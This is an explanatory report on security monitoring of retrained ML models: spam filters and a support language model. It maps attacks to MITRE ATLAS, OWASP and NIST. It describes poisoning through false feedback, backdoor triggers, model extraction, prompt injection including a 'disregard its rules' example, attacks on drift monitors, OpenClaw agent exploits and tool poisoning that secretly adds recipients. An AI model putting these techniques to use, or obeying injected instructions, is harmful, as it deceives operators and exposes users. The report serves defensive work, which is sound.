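# Monitoring deployed machine learning systems for new security threats after retraining

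## What does it mean to monitor a deployed model for attacks, and why does retraining matter?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, come from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Organisations use such models to filter mail, detect fraud, check identities and answer customers. Some people attack these models because they profit from wrong answers. Monitoring a deployed model for attacks means collecting evidence from the running system, such as inputs, outputs and each account's pattern of queries, and checking it for signs that someone is manipulating the model, copying it or extracting private information from it.

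Retraining complicates monitoring because the new model has different parameters and can make different mistakes. An attack that failed before retraining may work afterward, and an alarm tuned to the old model may miss attacks or go off constantly.

Suppose a mail provider runs two models. One is a spam filter, a classifier that the provider retrains every week on recent messages, using labels from users who press "spam" or "not spam". The other is a language model that answers customer-support questions, which the provider fine-tunes every quarter on recent support conversations. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studies a setup similar to the first, in which an organisation retrains the SpamBayes filter about once a week on everyone's incoming mail.

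### From data collection to redeployment

*Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine learning, divides a model's life into data processing, training, testing and deployment. For the spam filter, data processing means gathering, cleaning and labelling messages. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the filter's outputs match most of the labels. The provider then tests the filter on messages held back from training and, if the results are good enough, deploys it on the mail servers.

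*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) explains that a trained model in use makes predictions without changing its parameters, and that only training updates them. An ordinary deployed filter therefore learns nothing from the new scam messages it sorts. Those messages affect it only if the provider adds them to the next training set, trains the model again and replaces the old version with the new one.

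Security specialists divide the life cycle into more stages. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists 19, including security testing, incident response with rollback (a return to an earlier version), and continuous learning or retraining. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) lists 32, with a new stage wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they can access or how they get access. Labelling is a separate stage because a dishonest labeller can do things that an outsider cannot. Compression after training is another, because some manipulated models look harmless at full numerical precision but behave differently once compressed. A provider that tests only the full model before deploying the compressed one can therefore miss the manipulation.

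Batzolis and colleagues derived their scheme from earlier literature, not from measurements, but it includes a path that a linear pipeline from data to deployment would leave out. User feedback flows from the running application back into the training data, so hostile feedback on one version can shape the next. None of the 32 stages is devoted to this loop. Feedback collection, data sourcing and the operational systems between them each govern part of it. At the mail provider, these could easily belong to three teams, none of which regards the "not spam" button as its security problem.

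### Why and how organisations retrain

The usual reason for retraining is drift, which Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, describe with two probabilities. For a spam filter, *x* is the features of a message, such as its words and links, and *y* is its correct label. *P(x)* is how often each kind of message arrives, and *P(y|x)* is how likely a message with given features is to be spam. If only *P(x)* changes, as when more invoices arrive at the end of the tax year, the mix of mail is different but the old rules for identifying spam still hold. If *P(y|x)* changes, as when fraudsters adopt the exact wording of genuine delivery notices, the old rules no longer hold. Fernando and Komninos consider retraining necessary when both change together. When only *P(y|x)* has changed, they note that there may be too little new data to rebuild the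 model, and that one solution is to use a weighted mixture of old and new data.

Changing a spam filter carries risks, but a filter left unchanged can become much less effective. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of spam detection in text messages, found that performance dropped sharply on the latest spam. In one measurement, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.30% of legitimate messages but missed 18.90% of the spam.

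"Retraining" covers several practices that differ in pace and in who controls the data:

- Scheduled retraining on fresh data is the spam filter's weekly routine. The provider chooses the date and can inspect the data beforehand.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The provider's support model keeps most of what its original developer put into it and picks up the provider's products and tone.
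- Continuous learning turns live use into training data with little delay. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, describes a process that yields a new version of its Composer model every five hours.
- A change of base model replaces the foundation under a fine-tuned model. When the support model's supplier issues a successor, the provider has to fine-tune again on top of parameters it has never examined.

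Continuous learning leaves the least time for checks. Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on the suggestions that users accept or reject and releases new versions throughout the day. Cursor calls this approach unusual and contrasts it with providers that ship a named release every few months. A two-day security review fits easily into a quarterly release cycle and takes up much of a weekly one, but it can't be completed before each release if new versions come out every five hours.

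Behaviour can also change when the model's parameters don't. A language model in a product works from a standing prompt written by the operator, often with documents from a retrieval index and sometimes with tools such as a refund system. Rewriting the prompt, adding help pages to the index or connecting the refund tool can change how the system responds to customers. Batzolis and colleagues treat retrieval, updates and the permissions of AI agents as separate stages because each is open to attack in its own way. They warn that an attacker can combine individually permitted tool actions to produce an outcome that nobody authorised. A change log that records only model versions would not show when the refund tool was connected.

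### The main classes of attack

Several public catalogues name and classify attacks on these systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks on the training stage from attacks on the deployed model.

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input so that a deployed model misjudges it, without changing the model. Spam filters were among the earliest targets, with demonstrations published in 2004. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) recounts earlier work in which adding a fairly small number of words let through about half of the spam that had been blocked. Simple methods are often enough for real attackers, too. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain.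 Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing optimal changes.

Poisoning corrupts the training data, the feedback or the model file, so that the resulting model misbehaves. In a simulation by Nelson and colleagues, an attacker sent a spam filter messages full of ordinary words. The messages were correctly labelled as spam in the training set, so the filter came to associate everyday words with spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, roughly 1%, the filter blocked so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. The result concerns one learning method, and some filters use such a method as only one of several components. Spammers have also used poisoning against real mail filters. Bursztein (2018), writing about Google's defences in *Attacks against machine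 learning*, counted at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported masses of spam to Gmail as "not spam".

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose a poisoned spam filter works normally except that it lets through any message containing one odd reference number. The ordinary mail used to check the filter never contains that number, so the filter passes its tests. The attacker must first plant the association and later send the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

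Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, a customer might tell the support model to disregard its rules and approve a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material the model reads while doing its job, such as a forwarded email or a web page, and the user may not know they are there.

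Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters, usually through many queries. An attacker can submit thousands of messages to the provider's filter, record the verdicts, train an imitation on them, and then test spam on the imitation in private. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who similarly trained a shadow model of the security company Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to get past the real one.

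Training data can leak as well. An attacker may get a language model to reproduce passages from its training set, or may infer whether a particular record was in it. If the provider fine-tunes the support model on conversations that contain home addresses, a later user might get the model to reveal one. Each quarterly retraining adds new conversations, and so more private information to protect, even if no attacker has tampered with the data.

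### How watching for attacks differs from watching for errors

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as collecting and analysing runtime data to determine whether a system continues to operate as expected. This requires a baseline of normal behaviour and a threshold beyond which a departure counts as a problem. The contents of the baseline depend on the purpose of the monitoring, so *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) separates security monitoring from the monitoring of function and of operations.

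Operational monitoring of the spam filter measures whether the servers respond, how fast, and at what cost. These measurements can all look perfect during an attack. Naveed and colleagues point out that a machine learning system can stay available and return technically valid answers while its predictions or safety get worse, because nothing in the software has failed.

Accuracy monitoring catches more, but it measures averages, and attackers often need only a few errors. If the provider handles ten million messages a day and a fraudster gets 500 phishing messages past the filter, the error rate rises by 0.005 percentage points, far less than it varies on an ordinary day. Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused form of poisoning, which aimed to keep one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, from reaching its recipient. A well-informed attacker succeeded 90% of the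 time, and the recipient would have no reason to complain about an email they never saw.

Some attacks cause no errors. During model extraction, every verdict the filter returns may be correct, and the evidence is in the number and similarity of the queries and the accounts that sent them. Other attacks corrupt the data used to measure accuracy. If the provider scores its filter against user reports and spammers submit false "not spam" reports, a filter that lets their spam through will agree with those reports, and its measured accuracy will hold steady or even improve.

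Security monitoring therefore uses a wider range of evidence. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for building security into the whole life cycle, tracks performance along with the distribution of incoming data, the pattern of the model's confidence and the stability of the features behind its decisions. When these measures indicate drift, the framework starts a retraining procedure that checks the new data for poisoning and keeps earlier versions for rollback. The choice of statistic affects whether monitoring detects an attack. In one version of Nelson and colleagues' attack, poisoned messages making up 2% of the training mail contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. This attack would sharply raise a count of words but barely change a count of messages. An attacker who knew about the word count could send shorter messages.

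Attackers can also target the monitor. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examined malware classifiers together with the separate tools that detect drift in their inputs. It showed that attacks designed for the classifier work differently on the drift detector, so testing the security of one is not enough to establish the security of the other.

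Monitoring in practice does not yet meet these demands. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring in production and found none that covered the whole system, from data preparation through the model and its infrastructure to the business process that uses its output. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine reported one in live production. These figures cover all kinds of monitoring, so there is probably even less evidence on security monitoring.

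### Three rates of change

Monitoring is difficult for the mail provider because the attackers' methods, the models and the record of normal behaviour all change at different speeds. New attacks have no fixed schedule. In Bursztein's experience, they tend to follow a product launch or a sudden rise in what an attack can earn, as when the bitcoin price surged in late 2017 and people began hijacking Google's cloud computers to mine the currency. The spam filter changes every week and the support model every quarter, though the support model's prompt and help pages may change at any time.

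If the provider defines normal behaviour by the past 28 days, the baseline on the morning after a weekly redeployment comes entirely from four earlier versions of the spam filter. Starting a new baseline with each version solves that problem but leaves at most a week of data, and the baseline then includes the activity of any spammer who was already active when the new filter went live. The support model is fine-tuned quarterly, so its baseline has months to stabilise. But if someone publishes a new form of prompt injection a week after fine-tuning, the next scheduled training is about twelve weeks away, and until then the provider must rely on changes to the system around the model.

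## What do MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP lists and the NIST taxonomy contain?

A threat taxonomy is an organised catalogue of known attacks that gives teams a shared name and definition for each one. Without it, the mail provider's spam team might log an attack as "label abuse" while the support-model team logs the same attack as "bad feedback", and a search of the incident records for either phrase would miss the other team's entry.

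MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, which describes what attackers do at each stage of an attack. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), also a non-profit, publishes lists that rank risks so that developers know which to address first. NIST publishes a taxonomy mainly to standardise the meaning of terms. The same attack can have an entry in all three catalogues.

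### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes a tactic as the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack and a technique as a specific method of reaching that goal. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are defensive measures against particular techniques, and case studies, which break attacks down into the techniques used.

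One ATLAS tactic is Reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information for later use. It includes the technique Search Open Technical Databases, which has separate sub-techniques for journals, preprint collections and technical blogs. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for version 2026.07, explains that blogs often contain more practical detail than papers, such as the frameworks a company uses. If the mail provider's engineers blog about the base model behind their support assistant, an attacker can practise on their own copy of a similar model.

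The file has 16 tactics, and 14 of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI:

- AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from full knowledge of its internals to indirect use through a product. A spammer has indirect access to the spam filter simply by opening an account and sending mail to it.
- AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training an imitation of the target, poisoning the target or crafting inputs for it. MITRE warns that some of this work happens offline and is therefore hard to mitigate. It also leaves nothing in the provider's logs.

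The overlap with ATT&CK is useful because many attacks on models begin as ordinary break-ins. Someone might steal an employee's password, move from the mail servers to the training pipeline and alter the training data. In ATLAS, these steps fall under Credential Access, Lateral Movement and Persistence, so the network security team and the machine learning team can describe the incident as a single sequence.

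Since version 5.0.0, each technique also has a maturity label describing the evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as working "in a research or academic setting". "Demonstrated" means that the technique has worked in a realistic demonstration or a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attackers. "Realized" means that real attackers have used it in an incident.

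A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which covers collecting the models, data and software that a target has made public, is Realized, but its sub-technique for collecting datasets is only Demonstrated. The labels show whether an attack has happened, but not how often it happens or how much damage it does. A team that tested only Realized techniques would miss methods that researchers have published but criminals have not yet adopted.

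Several entries are directly relevant to retraining. MITRE describes Persistence as keeping a foothold through restarts and changed passwords, and notes that attackers often do this by leaving behind poisoned training data or manipulated models. If the provider replaces the filter but trains the new one on the same poisoned records, the corruption can return. The 2025 releases of ATLAS list Poison Training Data as a technique under both Persistence and Resource Development, the tactic for building up the means of an attack. The mitigations in those releases include testing a model for backdoor triggers and watching for drift that may indicate tampering (Validate AI Model), and recording the deployed model's inputs and outputs (AI Telemetry Logging).

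### How ATLAS has grown

MITRE's file dates the collection's creation to 23 October 2020. The two AI-specific tactics date from May 2021, and ten tactics modelled on ATT&CK followed in January 2022. MITRE added Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. These four additions concern what intruders do after they gain access to a network. The Lateral Movement entry describes AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

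ATLAS version 5.0.0, from September 2025, contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE. MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to develop that version's new techniques for attacking AI agents. Vectra AI reports 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, which came two months later.

Those later totals may be unreliable, because *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned set of online notes, says it took its technique counts mainly from Vectra AI, a commercial vendor, and not from MITRE's change log. The November totals are also out of date, because MITRE has added techniques since. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits one project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies.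 That project began in 2024 and finished its first phase with the April 2026 updates, so its figures overlap with the earlier totals and cannot be added to them. Readers can get a current total from the data file, which marks every entry as a tactic, a technique or another type of object.

MITRE's update page lists ATLAS updates in 18 separate months between June 2021 and October 2025, with a seven-month gap in 2024. The mail provider would have deployed about 30 versions of its spam filter during that gap. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter announced a move to monthly releases and a filter for sorting techniques by maturity. They also described the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a faster form of analysis for major incidents.

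Sixteen organisations contributed to this phase of the work, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. They see many attacks first-hand, but large banks and technology companies may face different attackers than a small mail provider does.

### OWASP's three lists

People sometimes refer to "the OWASP AI Top 10" as if it were one document. OWASP has three separate lists:

- The Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers models such as spam filters and fraud detectors. It dates from 2023 and never got past draft form. *OWASP*, an unsigned set of notes from 2026, describes version 0.3 as dormant.
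- The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs). It first appeared in 2023, and the current edition, the third, came out in August 2026.
- The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates its first edition to 9 December 2025, and it remains active.

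The 2026 LLM edition draws the boundary between OWASP's LLM and agentic lists. Its project leads explained in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) that the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application. Once the model has tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems, the risk belongs on the agentic list.

The mail provider's support model falls under the LLM list as long as it only drafts replies. Once someone connects the refund tool, the agentic list applies too. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) advises teams with anything close to an agent to use both lists, and notes that neither is complete on its own.

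It can be hard to tell which edition is current. The document's own page is dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), but Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that the project's main landing page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August. A team that checked only the landing page that week could have built its tests on an outdated list.

### What the 2026 LLM list ranks, and how

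The new edition has the same number of entries as the old one but a different order. Only the top two kept their places.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, now including instructions in images or audio |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Personal data, trade secrets or passwords that reach the wrong people |
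| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Untrustworthy models, datasets or software from outside |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupt data or models, now including subversion of fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, disrupts service or lets an attacker copy the model |
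| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Plausible but wrong output that people or software act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of system prompts, tool definitions and other text that users are not meant to see; formerly "system prompt leakage" |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the databases from which a model retrieves documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Model output that other software uses without checking it |

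In earlier editions, OWASP ordered the risks by a vote in which hundreds of practitioners chose the ones that mattered most. In 2026 it gave the vote 75% of the weight and a collection of real incidents the other 25%.

Published accounts give the size of that collection as either 7,714 or 6,639 records, and both figures are correct. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 records contained enough detail to be sorted. The ranking is therefore based on about 86% of the records, and classifier errors could also have affected the results.

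The project leads deliberately gave the data only a quarter of the weight. They told Help Net Security that one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of practitioners. The data could still move an entry when it differed widely from the vote.

The widest disagreements were over prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the danger, or if victims rarely noticed or reported successful attacks. To distinguish between these explanations, OWASP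 would need to know how many attacks were attempted and how many failed.

The published weights also leave a question about the calculation. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both ranked it second, a weighted average of its positions would be:

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2

Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the data, so its average would be at least:

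0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Averaging positions would have put prompt injection behind sensitive information disclosure, since a lower average means a higher place, so OWASP must have used another method. It may have combined scores, in which case a very large lead in the vote could outweigh a low score in the data, or it may have allowed for the defence effect. ReversingLabs reports that the 75 to 25 balance determined every final position, which favours the first explanation.

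Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among voters but near the top in the incident record, and it ended up seventh. Part of the gap may come from the choice of sources. A database of AI harms can include a confidently wrong answer whether or not an attacker caused it, while security practitioners tend to think first about attackers. For the mail provider, a support model that invents a refund policy is a problem, but an alarm designed to catch attackers would probably miss it.

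A risk can fall in the OWASP ranking without shrinking, so a lower rank is not a reason for a provider to remove its output checks. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened its scope. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the category fell because everything ranked above it had become more urgent.

For retraining, grouping the ten risks by when they arise is more helpful than their order. Eric separates the risks that arise while a system handles a single request from those that build up over its life. Supply chain risks and data and model poisoning are in the second group because they contaminate models, data or components that stay in use across requests. Limiting what the support model may do in a conversation reduces the harm from prompt injection, but it does not remove a poisoned record from the next fine-tuning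 set. For that, the provider has to check where its data and models came from.

### How NIST sorts and names attacks

NIST's taxonomy defines each type of attack by a set of properties, so that two people who use a term such as "poisoning" can check that they mean the same thing. It does not rank the attacks.

NIST published the first draft of its taxonomy in October 2019 (NIST, 2019). It covered training and testing, the two phases in which a data-driven model raises security problems of its own. In March 2023 NIST replaced it with a draft in a new series, AI 100-2, and final editions followed in January 2024 and March 2025. On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of the next edition under a new number, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. Until NIST completes that draft, the 2025 edition is the latest final version.

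Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks in the 2025 edition along several dimensions:

- The type of system is either predictive AI, which includes classifiers such as the spam filter, or generative AI, which includes the support model.
- The stage of the attack is training or deployment.
- The attacker's objective may be to make the system unavailable or unreliable, to make it produce particular wrong results, or to extract private information. For generative AI there is also misuse, which means getting around the restrictions on what a model will produce.
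- The attacker's capabilities include control over training data, labels, the model itself or the inputs it receives in use.
- The attacker's knowledge ranges from complete, known as white-box, to almost none, known as black-box.

These dimensions separate attacks that would otherwise fall under the same name, such as two poisoning attacks on spam filters. The attacker that Nelson and colleagues simulated controlled the text of the messages but not their labels, whereas the Gmail spammers that Bursztein reported influenced the labels. A check for mislabelled messages could therefore catch only the Gmail spammers.

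Vassilev told SC Media (*NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*) that the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy renamed the "abuse" class "misuse" to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards. It also divided supply-chain attacks into data poisoning and model poisoning, because so many organisations build on models from other companies. The edition added a section on AI agents and a standard index for referring to individual attacks.

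The 2026 draft keeps the same main dimensions, according to the abstract by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, and a second index in the draft covers only those attacks.

The draft's most visible change is that it uses the term "SI systems" where earlier editions used "AI systems". SI stands for "super intelligence", and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the wording to an executive order that told US agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. An ordinary spam filter would count as an SI system in the NIST draft, although "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a system far more capable than people. A compliance team that searches for "AI system" in both the draft and an earlier edition could wrongly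 conclude that NIST had dropped whole topics.

### Filing one attack under all three

Suppose a group of spammers opens several hundred accounts with the mail provider, sends its advertisements to them and marks every message as "not spam". The provider adds those reports to the next week's training data, and the retrained filter starts letting the advertisements through to other customers.

ATLAS divides this attack into steps. The spammers open the accounts, a technique called Establish Accounts. They then use the mail service to reach the filter, which falls under AI Model Access, and submit the false reports, which is Poison Training Data. When the new filter lets the advertisements through, they have achieved Defense Evasion, the tactic of avoiding detection by security software that uses AI. Defenders can look for evidence of each step, starting with a burst of new accounts several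 days before the filter changes.

OWASP's lists fit the spam filter less well. The LLM list does not strictly apply because the filter is a classifier, and the agentic list does not apply because the filter has no tools or memory. The right list is the Machine Learning Security Top 10, which is dormant. It has entries for data poisoning and model skewing, and its example of skewing is an attacker who feeds false feedback into a lending model's training data. That example closely matches the spam reports, but the list's ranking is not based on recent incident data.

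If the spammers instead corrupted feedback that the provider used to fine-tune its support model, the attack would fall under data and model poisoning, the fifth entry on the 2026 LLM list. Eric notes that this entry covers fine-tuning and continuous learning as well as the original training. A provider that followed only OWASP's newest lists would therefore have current guidance on poisoning for its support model but none written specifically for its spam filter.

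The NIST taxonomy classifies the original attack as poisoning of a predictive system during training. The spammers control some of the training messages and their labels, and they don't need to know the filter's parameters. Their objective is to make the filter produce particular wrong results. If they had reported ordinary mail as spam until the filter became unusable, the stage and capabilities would be the same, but the objective would be to make the service unreliable. The provider would need to look for different symptoms, because the first attack lets extra spam through and the second makes wanted mail disappear.

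OWASP has partly connected the catalogues. An appendix to the 2026 LLM edition maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, and Invicti notes that it specifies the version of each. The nine include ATLAS and two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI. They don't include NIST's attack taxonomy, so the provider would have to match OWASP's entries to it. In September OWASP (2026) also promoted a separate open guide that connects its generative AI material to established security and compliance frameworks.

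OWASP identifiers can change meaning between editions because OWASP numbers its entries by rank. "LLM05" meant improper output handling in the 2025 edition and means data and model poisoning in the 2026 edition. If the provider's incident log contains only "LLM05", a search for past poisoning attacks will return old cases of improper output handling. Recording the full form, "LLM05:2026", avoids this problem. ATLAS identifiers do not depend on rank, but the description of a technique can change from one monthly release to the next. For example, MITRE created Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) in 2021 and revised it in May 2026. A log that refers to an ATLAS technique should therefore also record the release.

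## How do organisations learn of new attacks and turn them into tests and alarms?

A security company or research group is usually the first to describe a new attack. If the attack depends on a flaw in a particular product, a vulnerability report may follow, and a catalogue entry can come weeks or months later. The mail provider's security team has to choose which of these sources to follow, then turn what it reads into tests of its systems and alarms on its logs.

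### Where news of an attack comes from

Catalogue releases are the easiest source to follow because someone has already sorted and named the attacks, but they come late. In one ATLAS technique, AI Service API, an intruder hides commands to a hacked machine in the normal traffic of an AI service. MITRE dated the entry 24 December 2025 and cited a Microsoft report published 51 days earlier. MITRE's network catalogue, ATT&CK, changes more slowly. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) say in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that MITRE updates it twice a year. The October 2026 ATT&CK release added AI-focused techniques, which a team that reads only ATLAS could miss.

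Threat reports from AI laboratories and security companies, such as Microsoft's, tend to arrive earlier and describe real attacks in detail. However, each company mostly sees attacks on its own products and customers, and it chooses what to publish and when.

Vulnerability reports cover flaws in particular products, and the main public scheme for numbering them is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Even the evasion of Proofpoint's email filter has a number, CVE-2019-20634, according to MITRE. The scheme works best when a supplier can fix the flaw with an update and list the affected versions. It suits weaknesses that a model has learned less well, because a filter that changes every week has no stable version to list. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), a MITRE research centre with corporate members, has planned reproducible reports of AI vulnerabilities with CVE's working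 group on AI.

Research papers can describe an attack years before criminals use it, but researchers study some systems far more than others. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) collected papers on attacks from leading journals and conferences since 2010. Computer vision accounted for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. More than 80% of the recorded attacks tried to make a model give wrong answers, and only 4% tried to slow it down or make it unavailable. A provider that relied on papers would read far more about altered images than about attempts to overload a mail filter.

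Incident databases record what has happened to other organisations. In October 2024, MITRE and more than 15 companies launched AI Incident Sharing, which lets organisations exchange anonymised accounts of attacks and accidents (MITRE, 2024). Anonymity encourages victims to report, but it may remove the product details that readers need to tell whether they are exposed. These databases also omit attacks that victims never noticed.

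Sharing groups can pass on warnings before anyone publishes them. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that the purpose of the project behind MITRE's incident scheme was to communicate new vulnerabilities rapidly. A small mail provider outside such a group may have to wait until a warning is published.

### How quickly MITRE analysed the OpenClaw incidents

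OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can run commands, read files and send messages on its user's systems without someone supervising each step. On 9 February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an analysis of four OpenClaw incidents, the earliest from 25 January and the latest from 3 February:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. Through them, the researcher could read stored passwords for connected services and take full control of the container in which the agent ran.
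- Researchers uploaded a poisoned "skill", an add-on package for the agent, to a public registry as a demonstration. They also exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer. This flaw received the number CVE-2026-25253.
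- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page with hidden instructions that made the agent keep taking orders from a remote server.

MITRE matched the steps of each incident to ATLAS techniques and drew the attack paths as a single graph. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the steps that attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques". The common ones included prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. A defence against one of these steps can stop several attacks, even if they start in different ways.

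The investigation produced seven new techniques, but MITRE listed the mitigations for malicious links, escape from the agent's container and changes to the agent's configuration as still under investigation. A team reading the report that week could have named these attacks and written tests for them, but would have had to work out its own countermeasures.

MITRE published its analysis only fifteen days after the first incident, but researchers had already found and disclosed all four problems, so MITRE did not have to discover a method that criminals were keeping secret. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, later found five malicious skills that OpenClaw's registry had not blocked between February and May. One had a file size inflated beyond the limits of the registry's scanners. Two others made money through techniques that Unit 42 considered novel, so a team that had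 tested everything in MITRE's report could still have been unprepared for them.

### From a new ATLAS entry to an alarm

On 30 March 2026 MITRE added AI Agent Tool Poisoning to ATLAS as AML.T0110. In this technique, an attacker tampers with an AI agent's tool so that the tool does something other than its stated job. Suppose the mail provider's support assistant now sends replies itself, using an email tool from an outside developer. The team has to find the new entry, decide whether it applies and, if it does, turn it into a working alarm.

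An organisation starts by comparing the new ATLAS release with the previous one. A short program can list every entry that has appeared, disappeared or changed, but many of the changes will be trivial. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's comparison of two ATT&CK releases lists a hyphen added to a web address. More than 20 ATLAS techniques have the same modification date, 27 May 2026, which suggests a bulk edit. New entries, rewritten descriptions and changed maturity labels deserve attention first.

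AML.T0110 itself has changed since March. An earlier definition, still visible in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, concerned harmless tools that an attacker compromised after they had become part of the agent's environment. The July version also covers tools that were malicious from the day of publication. A team that had dismissed the technique in April because outsiders could not alter its installed tools would have to reconsider. The July release also divides the technique into three sub-techniques:

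- Definition and Instructions covers malicious text in the description that a model reads to learn what a tool does. Its maturity label is Demonstrated.
- Implementation covers hidden behaviour in the tool's code. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the requested message but secretly adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The label is Realized, so real attackers have done this.
- Runtime Response covers a tool that deliberately returns misleading content or instructions to the model along with its results. The label is Feasible.

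Next, the team decides whether the entry applies. MITRE marks AML.T0110 as relevant to agentic AI, so it doesn't apply to the spam filter but does apply to the support assistant, which now has a tool. AI Service Web Interface, added in June, concerns malware that uses a public chatbot to relay commands to an infected computer, so it belongs with the provider's network team. The team should record why it marks each entry "not applicable", because connecting another tool to the assistant could make that reason wrong.

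The team then records the exposed email tool, its developer, exact version and permissions, and the data that passes through it. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* contains a similar record for that agent. One row lists moderation and scanning as the protection for skill code passing from the registry to the agent. The provider needs the exact version because, as MITRE warns, an installed copy can stay poisoned after the registry removes the package.

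The tests depend on the sub-technique. For Implementation, the provider can run the tool in an isolated environment, ask the assistant to send messages to test accounts, and compare the requested recipients with the actual ones. The test fails if there are any extra recipients. For Definition and Instructions, the provider can put a harmless but unauthorised instruction in a test tool's description and see whether the assistant follows it.

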